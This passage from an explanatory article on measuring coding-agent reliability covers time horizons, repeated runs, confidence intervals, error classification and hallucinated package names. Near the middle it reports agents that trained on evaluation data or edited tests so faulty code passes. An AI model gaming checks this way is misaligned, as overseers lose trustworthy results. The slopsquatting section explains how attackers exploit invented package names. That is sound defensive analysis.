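| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. But GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, when it should have been 44. Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, also had a very long 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon.

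In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

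Zhao showed that this does not follow, because the failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. If tasks differ in difficulty, the long tasks that an agent completes tend to be the easy ones. The invented mixture of easy and hard jobs has the same effect. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates that varied from task to task, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. Real tasks also vary in this way. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. The pipeline's owners therefore shouldn't assume that an agent needs less checking once it has got through the first hour.

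The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

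### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

A pipeline that can tolerate at most 2% faulty changes needs a 98% success rate, and METR's data provide little evidence about that range. Three curves for GPT-5 illustrate the problem. The first assumes Ord's constant rate and uses only the measured 50% horizon, while the other two pass through both measured horizons.

| Curve | 80% success | 98% success | 99% success |
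|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic | 25 minutes | 69 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 41 seconds | 14 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves give the same horizons at 50% and 80% success, but their horizons at 99% differ by a factor of two. Ord reports that the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20 when the curves are fitted to all the data, and calls them "deeply uncertain".

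METR says that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in 100 were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR still expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends.

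### What a 50% horizon means for dependable use

Critics object that a 50% chance of success is a poor measure for work that people need to rely on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates 80% horizons by converting models' scores on a general capability index to METR's scale. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. An estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026 is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

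Part of the gap could come from the conversion, since these estimates are not METR's own measurements. But METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Agents can notice and repair their errors, which is a good reason not to multiply raw error rates per step. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But these repairs don't make a 50% horizon any more dependable, because METR scores the work after the agent has made them. Any further improvement has to come from the rest of the pipeline. For example, researchers have completed a task of more than a million steps by having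 models vote on each step.

Another reply is that fixed targets such as 80% or 99% ignore how often people fail at long tasks. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, so an agent with a 50% chance at 12 hours would have done better than they did. But these people were new to the code they worked on, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The reply is persuasive for long, unfamiliar jobs but much weaker for the invented pipeline, whose developers get 99% of their small changes right.

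Those changes take a developer 30 minutes. To succeed on 98% of 30-minute tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 17 hours if its failure rate were constant, about 59 hours on a logistic curve as steep as GPT-5's, and about 101 hours on the matching Weibull curve. All three exceed the 16 hours beyond which METR's measurements become unreliable. METR's newcomers would probably need more than 30 minutes for the same change, which would raise all three figures. The pipeline's owners can't tell from a published horizon whether an agent meets their limit, so they have to run it on their own tasks.

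## Measure the error rate by running the same task many times

When the owners of the hypothetical pipeline test an agent on their own tasks, they need to find out whether fewer than 2% of the agent's changes are faulty and whether the same tasks fail each time. They can answer the first question by running the agent once on each of many tasks, but the second requires several runs per task.

### A procedure for repeated runs

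The team starts with a random sample of past requests, because hand-picked tasks tend to leave out vague requests and awkward old files, where an agent is most likely to fail. For each request, the team saves the code as it stood before the change and deletes the later history, so that an agent searching the repository can't find the original solution.

The team then records the model and harness versions, the prompt, the tools, the temperature and any limits on time or tokens, and keeps them fixed until the test is over. A team using a hosted model can't fix everything. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but the hosts could still change the software behind those names. A team comparing two agents should therefore alternate between them, so that any such change affects both. Ariño de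 la Rubia and Pafka also gave every run its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, and carried nothing over to the next run, so no agent could read notes from an earlier attempt.

Grading must be more thorough than the pipeline's own checks because the 2% limit applies before checking. Those checks catch 90% of faults, so if the team grades with them alone, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.8%, and the missed faults are the ones that would reach users. The team therefore needs additional tests or a careful human review.

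Wrongly rejecting good changes distorts the result even more. A grader that rejects 1% of good changes makes an agent with a 2% fault rate appear to have a rate of about 3%. In *EvoWeb*, a benchmark in which agents build web applications, the automated judge agreed with human graders on 87.7% of 300 tests (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026). A judge like that can separate a strong agent from a weak one, but it can't measure a fault rate of 2%. Grading a few known good solutions several times will show how often the grader wrongly rejects good changes.

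Finally, before it starts, the team decides how many runs to make, and it keeps every result. Jarmak warns against picking the best run after seeing the scores. If an agent's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the best of five scores will be about 1.7 points above its true average.

Suppose the owners run 200 tasks five times each and get these invented results:

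| Successful runs out of five | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 192 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |

Of the 1,000 runs, 980 succeeded, a pass rate of 98%. Of the 200 tasks, 192 passed on every run, so the all-runs pass rate is 96%. Three tasks account for 15 of the 20 faults. If the owners could fix whatever makes those three fail, the fault rate would drop from 2% to 0.5%.

### Put an interval around the rate

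A measured rate is only an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range around it. If a team repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For independent results that either pass or fail, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

```
center     = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × sqrt(p(1 - p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = measured rate
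n = number of independent results
z = 1.96 for 95% confidence
```

In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 302 of 312 runs (96.8%) obeyed the task's rules about data, with a Wilson interval from 94.2% to 98.2%. The interval extends further down than up because no rate can exceed 100%. A more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), gives a symmetric interval that can extend above 100%. It also gives an interval of zero width when every run succeeds, which would wrongly imply that an agent with ten perfect runs never fails.

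If the owners tried 1,000 different changes once each and found 20 faults, the Wilson interval for the fault rate would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. A measured rate of 2% therefore doesn't show that the agent meets the limit. The upper end of the interval falls below 2% only with 11 faults or fewer.

When a test finds no faults at all, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of n faultless changes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

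```
upper limit = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

If an agent makes 150 independent changes without an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%, for its error rate. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would get all 150 changes right only 4.8% of the time. The Wilson interval for the same result extends to 2.5%, mainly because it splits the 5% chance of missing the true rate between its two ends, while the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end.

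Allowing one fault raises the number of changes needed from 150 to 236, and allowing two raises it to 313. The team has to choose how many faults to allow before testing starts. Testing 150 changes and adding 86 more when a fault turns up gives a bad agent a second chance to pass.

Good agents can also fail the test of 150 faultless changes. An agent with a true fault rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 86% of the time. Stricter limits need longer tests. The pipeline's limit for a mistake that the checks can't detect is 0.2%, and showing that the agent meets it would take 1,500 faultless changes, or six weeks of the pipeline's output.

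### Why 150 runs are not 150 tasks

The rule of three needs independent results, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. Running 30 tasks five times each also gives 150 runs, but model A, which always fails 5% of tasks and always passes the rest, has a 21% chance of passing all 30 tasks, however many times the team repeats them. With 150 different tasks, its chance would be about 0.05%. For predicting results on new tasks, the safe value of n is the number of tasks, and 30 tasks without a fault support only the claim that the fault rate is below 10%.

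The size of this effect depends on how much tasks differ. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the five-run data in which Qwen-Turbo resembled model A and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled model B, in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* The problems came from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and each model attempted them with two prompts. The researchers dropped one of the 100 problems because a model returned no answers to it, which left 15,840 graded runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap between pass rate and all-runs pass rate, at 17.8 percentage points.

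The five runs usually agreed. On average, a model either passed or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The measured pass rate therefore depends mostly on which problems are in the test:

```
variance of the measured pass rate = (B + W/R) / N

N = number of tasks
R = runs per task
B = variance of the true chance of success between tasks
W = average of p(1 - p) over tasks, the variation between runs of one task
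```

Adding tasks reduces the whole variance of the estimated error rate, while adding runs per task reduces only the W/R term. Model A has no within-task variance (W = 0), so repeating a task doesn't improve the estimate. Model B fails every task 5% of the time, so it has no between-task variance (B = 0), and repeating a task improves the estimate as much as adding a new one.

An analyst who treats all runs as independent underestimates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W) is the correlation between runs of one task. The median ρ was 0.74, so with five runs per task the factor is about 4. A model's 495 runs with one prompt therefore give only as much information as about 124 independent runs, and the analyst's interval is half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking.

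The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be if the question is only about those 99 problems, because the choice of problems then adds no uncertainty. This is the case when owners rerun a fixed set of tasks to see whether an update has made their agent worse. They need the wider interval to forecast next month's faults, because those will come from new tasks.

That interval comes from resampling whole tasks. A program draws 200 tasks at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats and keeping each task's five results together, and computes the fault rate. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. For the invented results, this gives roughly 0.5% to 4%, compared with 1.3% to 3.1% if the owners treat the 1,000 runs as independent. Each task contributes only one result to the all-runs pass rate, so the owners can use a Wilson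 interval with n = 200, which gives 92.3% to 98.0%.

Resampling doesn't work if the original sample has no faults, since every resample will have none either. In that case, the owners should use the rule of three with the number of tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

```
best R = sqrt((W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))
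```

W/B was about 0.28 on their benchmark. Suppose it were the same in the invented pipeline. If preparing a task took half an hour of a developer's time ($50) and a run cost $1, the best number of runs per task would be about four. If a person also spent 12 minutes grading each run, a run would cost $21 and the formula would give less than one, so the owners should run each task once and spend the rest on new tasks. W/B could be quite different at a higher temperature, but a trial with two or three runs per task is enough to estimate it roughly.

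### Tasks that always pass and tasks that always fail

Repeated runs are more useful for separating systematic errors from random ones than for making the pass rate more precise. One example is the three-way split that METR found for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark that also examines how coding agents work, includes a similar test of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was inconsistent enough to show the variation.

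| Test | Runs per task | Always passed | Always failed | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR) | 6 | about 1/3 | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |
| GLM-5.1 (*AgentLens*) | 5 | 15 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

These proportions depend on how difficult the tasks are. GPT-5's tasks were close to its 50% time horizon, whereas an agent that gets 98% of small changes right will pass nearly all of its tasks every time.

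A total score can stay stable while results on individual tasks change. GLM-5.1's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, even though half of the scenarios changed between passing and failing. Similarly, Jarmak points out that repeated scores that barely differ may show only that the scoring is stable, since an agent can take different routes to the same score.

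Five runs are also too few to justify the labels "always passed" and "always failed". An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass five times in a row 59% of the time. By the exact version of the rule of three, five failures in a row support only the conclusion that the chance of success is below 45%, so a sixth attempt could still work. The owners of the pipeline could run each of their three failing tasks another 20 times for $60 in model costs. If all 25 attempts at a task failed, the same rule would put its chance of success below about 11%, and they could reasonably treat the error as systematic.

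### How many runs a comparison needs

When a team compares a new model or prompt with the old one, a difference between two single scores may be pure chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus showed this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in public software projects, with tests that check whether a repair works. They ran three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and gave each of these 12 setups ten attempts at every problem.

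A round is one run of every task. Over ten rounds of the same setup, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. One agent, DeepSWE-preview with a minimal harness, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could easily have reported a gain of three points. Lowering the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

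The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the improvement, d, and the standard deviation of the score between rounds, s:

```
rounds per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²
```

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Bjarnason and colleagues computed the number of rounds for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed.

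| True improvement | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a gain of two points takes nine rounds per agent, which is 4,500 runs each, or 9,000 for two agents. Using fewer tasks doesn't reduce the total much. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, s would rise from 1.5 to about 3.4 points, and each agent would need 45 rounds, which is still 4,500 runs. The formula also compares the agents only on the tasks in the test, so it can't show whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

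The owners of the invented pipeline need to detect even smaller differences. Suppose an update cuts the agent's fault rate from 2% to 1%. The owners would need about 2,300 changes from each version, more than two months of the pipeline's output, to have an 80% chance of confirming this on separate samples. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out.

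Few teams repeat every experiment, because doing so is expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that three rounds of every setting in its experiments would have cost about $7,500. The researchers ran three rounds of all eight unmodified agents and nine of the 24 modified ones, and a single round of the other 15. A single round is enough for those 15 if the modified agents' results vary about as much as the unmodified agents' do, which the researchers checked on the nine. On a set of 87 tasks, they put the noise floor, the threshold below which chance could explain a difference, at 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points.

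Newer models still vary between rounds, some much more than others. Nukrai and colleagues gave agents ten successive requests for each of 32 web applications and repeated the whole test three times for seven proprietary models. Their grade runs from 0 to 1 and gives less credit for later work if an earlier request went badly, because a user might have given up by then.

| Model | Mean grade | Standard deviation over three rounds |
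|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The gap of 0.001 between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 is too small to be meaningful, because the standard deviations are more than 20 times as large. Three rounds are also too few to measure well how much a model's grades vary, so Fable 5 may be less steady than it looks. If grades follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 8 times the published figure.

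### One task, hundreds of runs

A team with a single important job can't average over many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case with 584 runs of one task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The researchers scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The starting program scored 0.7148.

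The main experiment paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The standard deviation across runs of one pairing was typically 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. If a team compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent would come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

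Larger differences were easier to detect. All but one of the 312 runs beat the starting program, so even a single run was good evidence that the agents helped. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, which would take about 21 runs per model to detect. These numbers apply to a task with a continuous score and plenty of room for improvement. Results may vary much less for a small bug fix that either works or doesn't.

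Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained the program on data reserved for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score one by one. Excluding these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the pairing averages. The averages therefore gave little sign of the problem, but a team that kept the highest-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules.

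The researchers found these runs by tracing how every delivered program used the data and reading each suspicious case themselves. Rejecting programs that scored much better on the evaluation data than on the hidden flights would have been simpler, but it would have rejected two programs that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on the evaluation data.

In a pipeline for small changes, an agent might edit a test so that faulty code passes, or write code that returns the exact answers the test expects. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for such tricks before it publishes a result. The invented pipeline's owners should count these tricks as faults even if every test passes. At a rate of 10 in 312, or 3.2%, the tricks alone would exceed the owners' 2% limit.

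### Read consistency beside accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from the pass rate. They propose twelve metrics of reliability in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness covers how well an agent copes with faults in its tools, changes in its environment and rewordings of the request. Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers rule violations and the harm they cause.

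The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. The tasks came from *τ-bench* and from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers combine the metrics into one score, which they describe as a subjective choice. Neither benchmark tests the kind of code changes that the pipeline makes.

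Their measure of outcome consistency is easy to misread. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the chance of success on each task.

| Agent | Pass rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 100% | 1 |
| Model A | 95% | 1 |
| Model B | 95% | 0.81 |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score because its outcome never changes. Rabanser and colleagues found that some real models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time. They also found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. A consistency score is therefore useful only for comparing agents with similar pass rates, such as models A and B.

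The score also depends on the number of runs. With only a few runs, chance agreement makes an agent look more consistent than it is. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the score would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or return errors, but several did much worse on GAIA when requests were reworded without changing their meaning. The pipeline's owners can copy this test by writing each request in five ways and running every version several times. This can reveal tasks that pass with one wording and fail with another, which rerunning the original request would never show. A clearer request may be enough to fix them.

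## Find the errors that keep coming back

Repeated runs show the owners of the invented pipeline which tasks fail. To stop those failures from recurring, they also need to know what went wrong each time and how often the same error occurs elsewhere.

### Sort failures by cause

*Unreliable in Practice* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed when they ran. Seven models wrote the programs, without any tools, as solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in four languages. The collection leaves out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because they produce no error message from which to identify the mistake. It would therefore not include an error such as a wrong age boundary that shuts out 18-year-olds.

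The 86,726 failures must be divided by the number of programs written to get an error rate. Each model wrote 8,255 C++ programs from the basic prompt. Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486 compile errors, or about one for every three programs, while gpt-oss-120b, a newer, larger model, made 102, or one for every 81. The other five models include GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all seven are well behind today's best models. The study is therefore better evidence of which errors occur than of how often current models make them.

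The commonest errors depend on the language. The percentages below are shares of all compile errors or all runtime errors in that language.

| Language | Commonest compile errors | Commonest runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | missing import (57%), type mismatch (20%) | index out of bounds (60%), out of memory (11%) |
| Java | type mismatch (43%), missing public class (16%) | index out of bounds (46%), mishandled input (26%) |
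| C | missing import (36%), type mismatch (22%) | index out of bounds (51%), out of memory (32%) |
| Rust | type mismatch (43%), missing import (21%) | numeric overflow (44%), index out of bounds (28%) |

A type mismatch is an attempt to combine incompatible kinds of value, such as a plain number and an object for very large numbers. An index is out of bounds when it refers to an item that doesn't exist, such as the eleventh item in a list of ten.

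Some differences in errors between languages reflect only which errors become visible. When a number grows too large for its storage, a Rust program in debug mode stops with an error, but a program in C, C++ or Java usually continues with a wrong number. Overflow may therefore be as common in those languages as in Rust, but a team that collects failures only from error messages will miss it.

The most frequent errors also differ between models. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compile errors in C++, 532 were missing imports, so a simple tool that adds imports could have repaired 93% of them. The same tool would have been almost useless for gpt-oss-120b, which made that error once.

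The 86,726 failures were too many to sort by hand, so two experts independently labeled a sample of 600, and the researchers tested models on that sample. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, which matched the human labels exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and on whether the error occurred during compilation or at runtime. When a crash left little information, the model tended to label it "out of bounds", even if the program had run out of memory.

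A hand-labeled sample makes it possible to correct for such a bias:

```
corrected count = classifier's count × precision / recall

precision = share of the classifier's labels of this kind that are right
recall    = share of the true cases that the classifier labels correctly
```

Suppose a classifier labels 50 failures as wrong boundaries, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. Then 40 of the labels are right, and those 40 are half of the true total, so the corrected count is 80. Nogueira and colleagues found that this correction did not change their overall trends.

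### Errors that survive feedback

In the same study, a model whose program failed received the test results and had up to two chances to correct it. The table shows what happened to some of the compile errors.

| Error | Error still there | Error gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Ownership error (Rust) | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
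| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Missing public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |

Ownership errors break Rust's rules about which part of a program may use a value. Like type mismatches, they often involve several places in the code, which may explain why a third of them survived. One in five missing imports also survived, although each takes only one line to fix and Nogueira and colleagues describe them as errors that feedback resolves reliably.

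Crashes were harder to repair. Depending on the original error, roughly 60% to 75% of the revised programs still crashed or failed to compile, and fewer than 10% passed all tests. The 60% to 75% figure can't be compared with the "error still there" column, because it includes any crash or compile error, including new ones.

The success rates are low partly because the problems are hard. A model that can't solve a problem will fail its tests even if it repairs an import correctly. A current coding agent can also run the compiler dozens of times before it submits a change, so few compile errors should remain, but it has nothing to respond to when an error produces no message.

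### Count what returns

To count repeated errors, the pipeline's owners need a rule for when two errors are the same. A workable label combines the kind of mistake with the thing it concerns, such as "missing import: math" or "wrong boundary: minimum age". The label "import error" is too broad because it covers both a forgotten import line and an invented package. Using the full error message could make one repeated error look like several different ones, because the message may contain a line number that changes from run to run.

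For each failure, the owners store this label, the request, the model and harness versions, the faulty code, and the result of any feedback. They should include errors that the agent repaired on its own. In the invented month, only 20 finished changes were faulty, but 150 generated versions contained an error, so recording all of them gives the owners much more evidence of which errors recur.

Suppose the owners then rerun each of the 20 failed tasks ten times, at a cost of $200, and send the pipeline's error messages back to the agent. These are invented results:

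| Error | Faulty changes | Reruns with the same error | Still there after an error message | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 12 | 20% | 1 of 12 | 0 |
| Invented package | 5 | 50% | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary | 3 | 90% | no message | 2 |

The owners should deal with wrong boundaries first. These are the rarest errors, but they return in nearly every rerun and account for both escaped faults. Missing imports are the most common, but a rerun usually avoids them and the checks catch the rest.

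The 50% figure for invented packages is ambiguous. Each name might have a 50% chance of reappearing in each rerun, or half of the names might reappear every time and the other half never. Retrying would help in the first case, but in the second it would not get rid of the half that always reappear.

### Invented package names

A package is ready-made code that a program can fetch from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) reports that 19.7% of the packages these models recommended did not exist. That share averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

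The researchers then took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in every run, 39% never reappeared, and the other 18% reappeared in only some runs. If every name had a 50% chance of reappearing in each run, only about one in 1,000 would have reappeared all ten times. Many of these names were therefore systematic errors, and many others were random.

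Ten reruns can't show for certain which names were random errors. A name with a 10% chance of appearing in each run has about a 35% chance of being absent from all ten, so some of the names that "never" came back would appear again with more runs. The figures also come from requests that had already produced an error once, on models from 2024 or earlier.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results show how often newer models invent names but not whether they invent the same names again when a prompt is rerun.

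| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4 mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest rate per answer. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov had also set it to minimal reasoning effort to save money.

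At these rates, the hypothetical pipeline's 2,000 package mentions a month would include 73 to 100 invented names. The example uses a lower figure, 5, because its agent mostly edits existing programs that already have the packages they need, and because the agent can run the code and notice when an installation fails.

### How valid imports became errors

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, partly because they treated import names as package names and looked for them in a list of packages. A Python package's import name often differs from its name in the registry. For example, PyYAML is imported with `import yaml`, and `opencv-python` with `import cv2`. If the import name wasn't in the list, correct code counted as an error.

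The list also dated from 2025, so it lacked packages published between then and the test. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, checks every name against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages and 51 were names of packages that had already existed. Most of the rest were names that no registry would accept.

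The corrected method treats imports and install commands differently. A name that appears only in import statements is acceptable if a real package provides it, even if the package itself has a different name. A name in an install command must match a package's name exactly, because the installer will fetch whatever has that name. Any team that counts invented packages needs the same distinction. A failure count that drops by a fifth after such a correction is a good reason to read some raw failures before trusting a total.

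All five models invented 104 of the same names, down from 127 in earlier versions. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. A short list of known bad names would therefore have caught many of these mentions, but it would probably catch fewer on new prompts, since the list comes from answers to these ones.

The shared names are also unusually easy for a reviewer to mistake for real ones at a glance. Just over half are one character away from the name of a real package, whereas Gooding reports that only 13% of all the invented names in the 2024 data were that close.

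### Why it isn't enough that a package exists

A pipeline can look up each package name in the registry and reject the change if the name isn't there, but this works only until somebody publishes a package under the invented name. PyPI and npm let anyone publish without prior review, so an attacker can upload harmful code under a name that models often invent. The lookup then succeeds, and the installer fetches the attacker's package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

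An early experiment showed that people or programs do try to install packages whose names models invent. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, although we can't tell from the count how many downloads resulted from a model's advice.

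Churilov found that people had registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other package names that had hosted malware before the test, though the registries had since removed it. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for six months. Churilov found no sign that this led to more registrations, but with so few names, the study could have detected only a large increase.

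*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives a much higher figure for names that pass a lookup. Its detector raised 179 flags on package names in the output of two Llama models, and 90 of those flags were for names that already existed on PyPI. The paper describes these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 36 of the 90 were for `pil`, and a correct program that uses Pillow contains the line `import PIL`. Another 18 were for names such as `faiss` and `skimage`, which are also the import names of well-known packages. At least some of these flags may therefore repeat the mistake in Churilov's earlier versions. The names are still dangerous, because an agent that sees `import skimage` and installs `skimage` gets something other than the intended `scikit-image`.

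Another check is the date of a package's first release. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model can't have learned about such a package in training, so the match between the name it wrote and the package is probably a coincidence or a trap. But an agent that searches the web could have found a new package legitimately, so a recent date justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an error.

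Raj and Sahu's detector also uses information about each package. Their machine-learning classifier worked only as well as a simple rule that flags a package if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a link to GitHub. An attacker could get past this rule by supplying either one, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against an attacker who tried to evade it.

For the invented pipeline, a list of approved packages is safer than a test for suspicious ones. The harness translates import names into package names, then compares each package with the list. Suppose 1,950 of the 2,000 monthly mentions are on it. The harness looks up the other 50 in the registry, searches for them in public malware records and checks their release dates. A developer then spends five minutes on each one that remains, which costs at most about $420 a month. The checks have to come before installation, because a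 harmful package can do damage as soon as the installer runs it.

### Security flaws that recur

An invented package name is easy to recognize when it recurs, but it is harder to tell whether a model tends to produce a certain kind of insecure code or did so by chance in one sample.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had three open-weight models write three C++ programs for each of 851 contest tasks. They ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that report memory errors and overflows as they happen. These are the shares of compiled programs with at least one violation:

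| Author | Lowest of three rounds | Highest of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% | 10.0% |

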